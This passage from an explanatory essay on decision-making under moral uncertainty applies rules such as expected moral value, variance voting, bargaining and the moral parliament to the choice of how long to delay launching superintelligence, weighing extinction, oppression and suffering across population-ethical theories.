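The conclusion also holds with a smaller future and less extreme credences. With 10^14 future lives of 80 years each, the delay is worthwhile if one's credence in the total view is above about 0.13%. This rule would therefore rarely support Bostrom's 2026 recommendation of a short wait, even for someone who thinks presentism is very probably true.

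### Asymmetric views also have unlimited stakes

Greaves and Ord acknowledge that their result would fail for any theory on which the case for taking the risk grows without limit as the threatened population grows. They doubt that any serious theory meets this condition, apart from some critical-level views. Rozendal argues that asymmetric views also meet it. If a fixed share of future lives will be bad, a future with twice as many people contains twice as much suffering, and preventing that suffering may count in favour of extinction.

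Rozendal sets aside strict views, on which good lives count for nothing, as implausible. On moderate views, good lives count but bad ones count for more. To add both kinds to the illustration, suppose that 99% of future lives are good and 1% are bad, and that on the total view a good life is worth +1 and a bad one -1. The average life is then worth 0.98. On a strict view where a bad life counts k times as much, the average life is worth -0.01 × k. With equal credence in the total view and this strict view, survival has negative expected moral value only if k is above 98. If a moderate view where good lives keep their full value replaces the strict one, k has to be above 197.

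The next table shows how much weight a bad life must have, relative to a good life on the total view, to reverse the case for the delay if the theories get equal credence.

| Share of future lives that are bad | If good lives count for nothing on the asymmetric view | If good lives count fully |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 998 | 1,997 |
| 1% | 98 | 197 |
| 5% | 18 | 37 |
| 10% | 8 | 17 |
| 25% | 2 | 5 |

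The threshold also depends on how much credence each view gets. If 1% of lives are bad, it falls from 98 to about 11 for someone with 90% credence in the strict view and 10% in the total view. MacAskill suggests counting suffering up to ten times as heavily as happiness. At equal credence, the strict view would then reverse the verdict only if more than 8% of lives were bad, and the moderate view only if more than 15% were. These figures treat all bad lives as equally bad. If some people endured extreme torture, a much smaller share of bad lives could reverse the verdict.

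Large populations therefore do not settle the matter in favour of survival. They make theories with limited stakes, such as presentism, irrelevant to the decision, which then depends on theories whose stakes keep growing with the population. A small shift in the expected share of bad lives can change the result. Rozendal calls such an expected value fragile, but argues that people should still act on their best estimate, since doing nothing is also a choice with enormous stakes.

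The same reasoning changes the ranking of extinction and oppression. In the first illustration, the loss from mild oppression was 80,064 billion units on both the total view and a person-affecting view that counts everyone who will exist. The loss from extinction was 100,080 billion on the total view but only 80 billion on the person-affecting view. With equal credence in the two, the expected loss from extinction is about 50,080 billion. Reducing the risk of mild oppression by one percentage point is then worth 1.6 times as much as reducing the risk of extinction by the same amount. Extinction is the greater expected loss only if credence in the total view is above about 80%. This calculation treats each loss separately and uses the same unit for both theories.

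### Objections to letting the stakes decide

Many people will object that the rule lets the theory with the largest numbers determine the choice. Greaves and Ord compare this worry to a case Bostrom calls Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises any reward you name. However little you trust the stranger, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet the option with the highest expected value. This seems absurd, and multiplying a one-in-a-million credence by 10^18 life-years may seem equally absurd.

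They reply that population ethics is more like buying home insurance, which is sensible even if the chance of making a claim is well under 1%. Given the state of the debate, they think everyone should have at least about 1% credence in the total view or something close to it. Their reply is convincing for the version of the AI example with 10^14 future lives, where a credence of 1% is ample, but it doesn't support relying on a one-in-a-million credence.

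Greaves and Ord are less comfortable with another consequence. However low one's credence in the total view, for any population of very happy people, some far larger population with lives barely above the combined critical level has higher expected moral value. Someone who rejects the total view because of the Repugnant Conclusion would therefore still have to act on a very similar conclusion. They see this as a reason to modify the rule for extreme cases. They also think it is reasonable to reject the rule altogether, although they think the alternatives have serious problems too.

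Theories with infinite stakes cause a more basic difficulty. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, consider a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Any credence in it, however small, would forbid a lie that saved ten lives. But failing to save those lives might also be infinitely wrong, so both options have infinite values on some theory and the sum is undefined. They answer that ordinary decisions face the same problem, because nobody can rule out an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. They think any solution for ordinary decisions should also work for moral theories.

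Another objection is that Greaves and Ord leave out many theories. The person-affecting views they include, presentism and necessitarianism, are among the hardest to defend. Many others, such as Thomas's versions of the asymmetry, do not give each outcome a fixed value. On still others, adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse nor exactly as good. Greaves and Ord exclude both kinds of theory because they have little idea how to fit them into the rule.

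Including them could leave the rule without an answer. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.99% certain of utilitarianism but has 0.01% credence in a theory on which one person's welfare can't be compared with another's. This person must choose between saving a hundred lives and preventing a different person's headache. One natural extension of the rule prefers an option only if it has the higher expected value under every way of filling in the missing comparisons. Some ways make the headache enormously important, so the extended rule favors neither option. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the theories to have equal influence, but that gives up the common unit on which Greaves and Ord's numerical estimates depend.

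The choice of scale can also reverse the conclusion when both theories have unlimited stakes. Rozendal describes a future with 10^21 good lives and half as many bad ones, all equally intense. On a moderate asymmetric view, bad lives count ten times as much as good ones. This could mean that good lives matter a tenth as much as they do on the total view, or that bad lives matter ten times as much. With equal credence in the two theories, the future is better than extinction on the first reading and much worse on the second. The asymmetric view itself does not determine which reading is right.

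The verdict between the total view and presentism is harder to reverse in this way. To reverse it in the illustration with 10^20 future lives, someone with equal credence in both views would have to think that each living person matters ten million times as much on presentism as on the total view. Few people would accept that ratio unless they were trying to avoid the conclusion.

MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, concludes that moral uncertainty supports few practical conclusions by itself, since the result depends on how one compares theories and how several moral questions interact. For example, MacAskill and colleagues argue that uncertainty should make us give extra weight to relieving suffering, because some plausible theories treat it as more important than creating happiness and none treat it as less important. This lowers the value of human survival.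 They also argue that uncertainty gives us some reason to create happy people, which raises that value, because person-affecting views treat creating them as neutral rather than bad.

### Rules that limit the influence of large numbers

Other rules avoid multiplying small credences by huge stakes. The simplest is to follow one's favourite theory, but this ignores every other theory, and its recommendations can change abruptly. Someone with 51% credence in presentism would support a short pause before launching superintelligence, but if that credence fell to 49%, they would support a delay of decades.

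MacAskill and colleagues prefer expected moral value when theories are comparable. When they are not, they recommend variance voting, which rescales each theory so that the values it gives to the options have the same variance, a standard measure of spread. This is meant to make a theory's influence depend only on one's credence in it. If there are two options, rescaling makes the difference between them equally large on every theory, so the option with more total credence behind it wins. With more options, variance voting can favour a compromise.

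Bargaining rules go further in that direction. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine that each theory has a representative and that these representatives negotiate. The version in the table below uses the Nash solution, a standard tool from economics:

- If the representatives fail to agree, a lottery picks each theory's favourite option with a probability equal to one's credence in that theory.
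- For every possible agreement, work out how much each theory gains compared with the lottery.
- Raise each gain to the power of one's credence in the theory, multiply the results and choose the agreement with the highest product.

Multiplying all of a theory's values by a million does not change which agreement wins, so bargaining needs no common unit.

The table applies these rules to the earlier choice of launch date with a 20% initial risk, where the best wait was 8 months for people now alive and 29 years for humanity's long-run survival. The options for variance voting are waits of 0 years, 8 months, 11 years and 29 years. Expected moral value is calculated assuming that 10^20 future lives are at stake and that both theories count life-years equally. All the results are illustrative.

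| Rule | 1% credence that only long-run survival matters | 40% credence | 60% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | 8 months | 8 months | 29 years |
| Expected moral value | 29 years | 29 years | 29 years |
| Variance voting | 8 months | 11 years | 11 years |
| Bargaining | 10 months | 8 years | 13 years |

Expected moral value gives the longest delay in every column, and the delay under bargaining changes smoothly with credences. In this example, variance voting and bargaining support a pause of roughly a decade for anyone with substantial credence in both theories. With only 1% credence in long-run survival, they allow a launch within a year.

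Under variance voting, adding an option that neither theory favours can change how the other options rank. In the table, an 11-year wait beats an 8-month wait once credence in long-run survival exceeds 29%. If we add a 100-year wait to the list, the threshold falls to 15%. The 100-year wait is so bad for the living that it widens the range of values on the theory that focuses on them, so the difference between 8 months and 11 years counts for less. Measuring the spread across all possible choices could avoid this, but Greaves and Ord say such a measure is difficult to define precisely.

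Bargaining has a similar weakness, because the result depends on what would happen without an agreement and on whether the representatives negotiate over one decision or many. In a working-paper version of their study, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found bargaining somewhat less prone to domination by unlikely theories but tentatively preferred expected moral value. In the published version, they leave open whether bargaining is better than a form of expected moral value that rescales theories to have equal influence.

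### Trading between theories

In the moral parliament, which Bostrom (2009) proposed as a metaphor, each theory gets delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate before they vote. Under simple majority voting, a theory's delegates could ignore everyone else if they held 51% of the seats. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, therefore favour proportional chances voting, in which a motion with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of passing, so even a small group has something to offer in a negotiation.

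Suppose 45% of the delegates represent presentism, 35% the total view and 20% a suffering-focused view. The presentists want a short pause and the total-view delegates want a long one. The suffering-focused delegates care less about the length of the pause than about avoiding safety methods that might keep people alive in terrible conditions. They could support a longer pause if developers used the time for research that lowered the risks of both extinction and mass suffering. The total-view delegates would lose little by agreeing, and the two groups would have 55% of the votes. The presentists could make a rival offer, such as a shorter pause with the same research. Either deal would include the research, because the suffering-focused delegates want it much more than the others would object to it.

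Some rules divide resources instead of votes. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) explores an approach that gives each theory a share of a person's money and time equal to the person's credence in it. Representatives of the theories can then trade with each other. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor who gives 60% of their donations to global health and the rest to charities for future generations. A foundation could divide its grants in the same way among AI safety, preventing dictatorship and reducing s-risks. A decision to launch or delay superintelligence is much harder to divide, because the world cannot launch it for some people and delay it for others.

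Rozendal recommends similar trades between people who disagree. If one group spends money making a disputed future more likely and another spends the same amount making it less likely, both waste their money. They would do better to fund something they both value instead. Rozendal thinks AI alignment is important on practically every theory, because advanced AI could produce futures far better or far worse than extinction. This is a good reason for people with different theories to work on alignment together, though they would still need to avoid methods that prevent extinction but increase suffering.

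### Research before an irreversible choice

Expected moral value also gives a reason to investigate moral questions before acting. MacAskill and colleagues describe a foundation choosing between two grants of $10 million. Bed nets would provide 100,000 years of healthy life. A campaign against cages would improve the lives of 380 million hens. The foundation's leader is 99% sure that this has no value, and gives a 1% chance to the view that helping one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The campaign's expected value is therefore 38,000 healthy human years, so the foundation should buy bed nets.

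Learning the truth first would give the leader a 1% chance of switching to a grant worth 3.8 million years. The expected value of the decision would rise from 100,000 to 137,000 years, so the knowledge would do over a third as much good as the original grant. Similarly, a pause before launching superintelligence would be more valuable if people used it to find out which futures are worth aiming for.

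How much they could learn is uncertain. Rozendal observes that moral philosophers have tended to produce more theories rather than agree on one. He thinks research into how the future is likely to go would reduce our uncertainty more than moral philosophy would. For example, better estimates of how many future minds would suffer could show whether the total view and an asymmetric view disagree about survival.

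### Deciding on behalf of people who disagree

All of these rules start from one person's credences, but a government acts for millions of people who hold different theories. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Moral uncertainty and public justification*, connect the literature on moral uncertainty with a liberal tradition that allows the state to act only in ways it can justify to all reasonable people. On a demanding reading, that principle would count against both an early launch that risks everyone's lives and a long delay that denies older people a cure. It is easier to justify safety research that protects the living, keeps later generations free and makes mass suffering less likely, because people can support it for different reasons. But the principle gives no obvious answer when a system is ready and the only choice left is whether to launch it, since waiting also imposes a burden that some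 reasonable people would reject.
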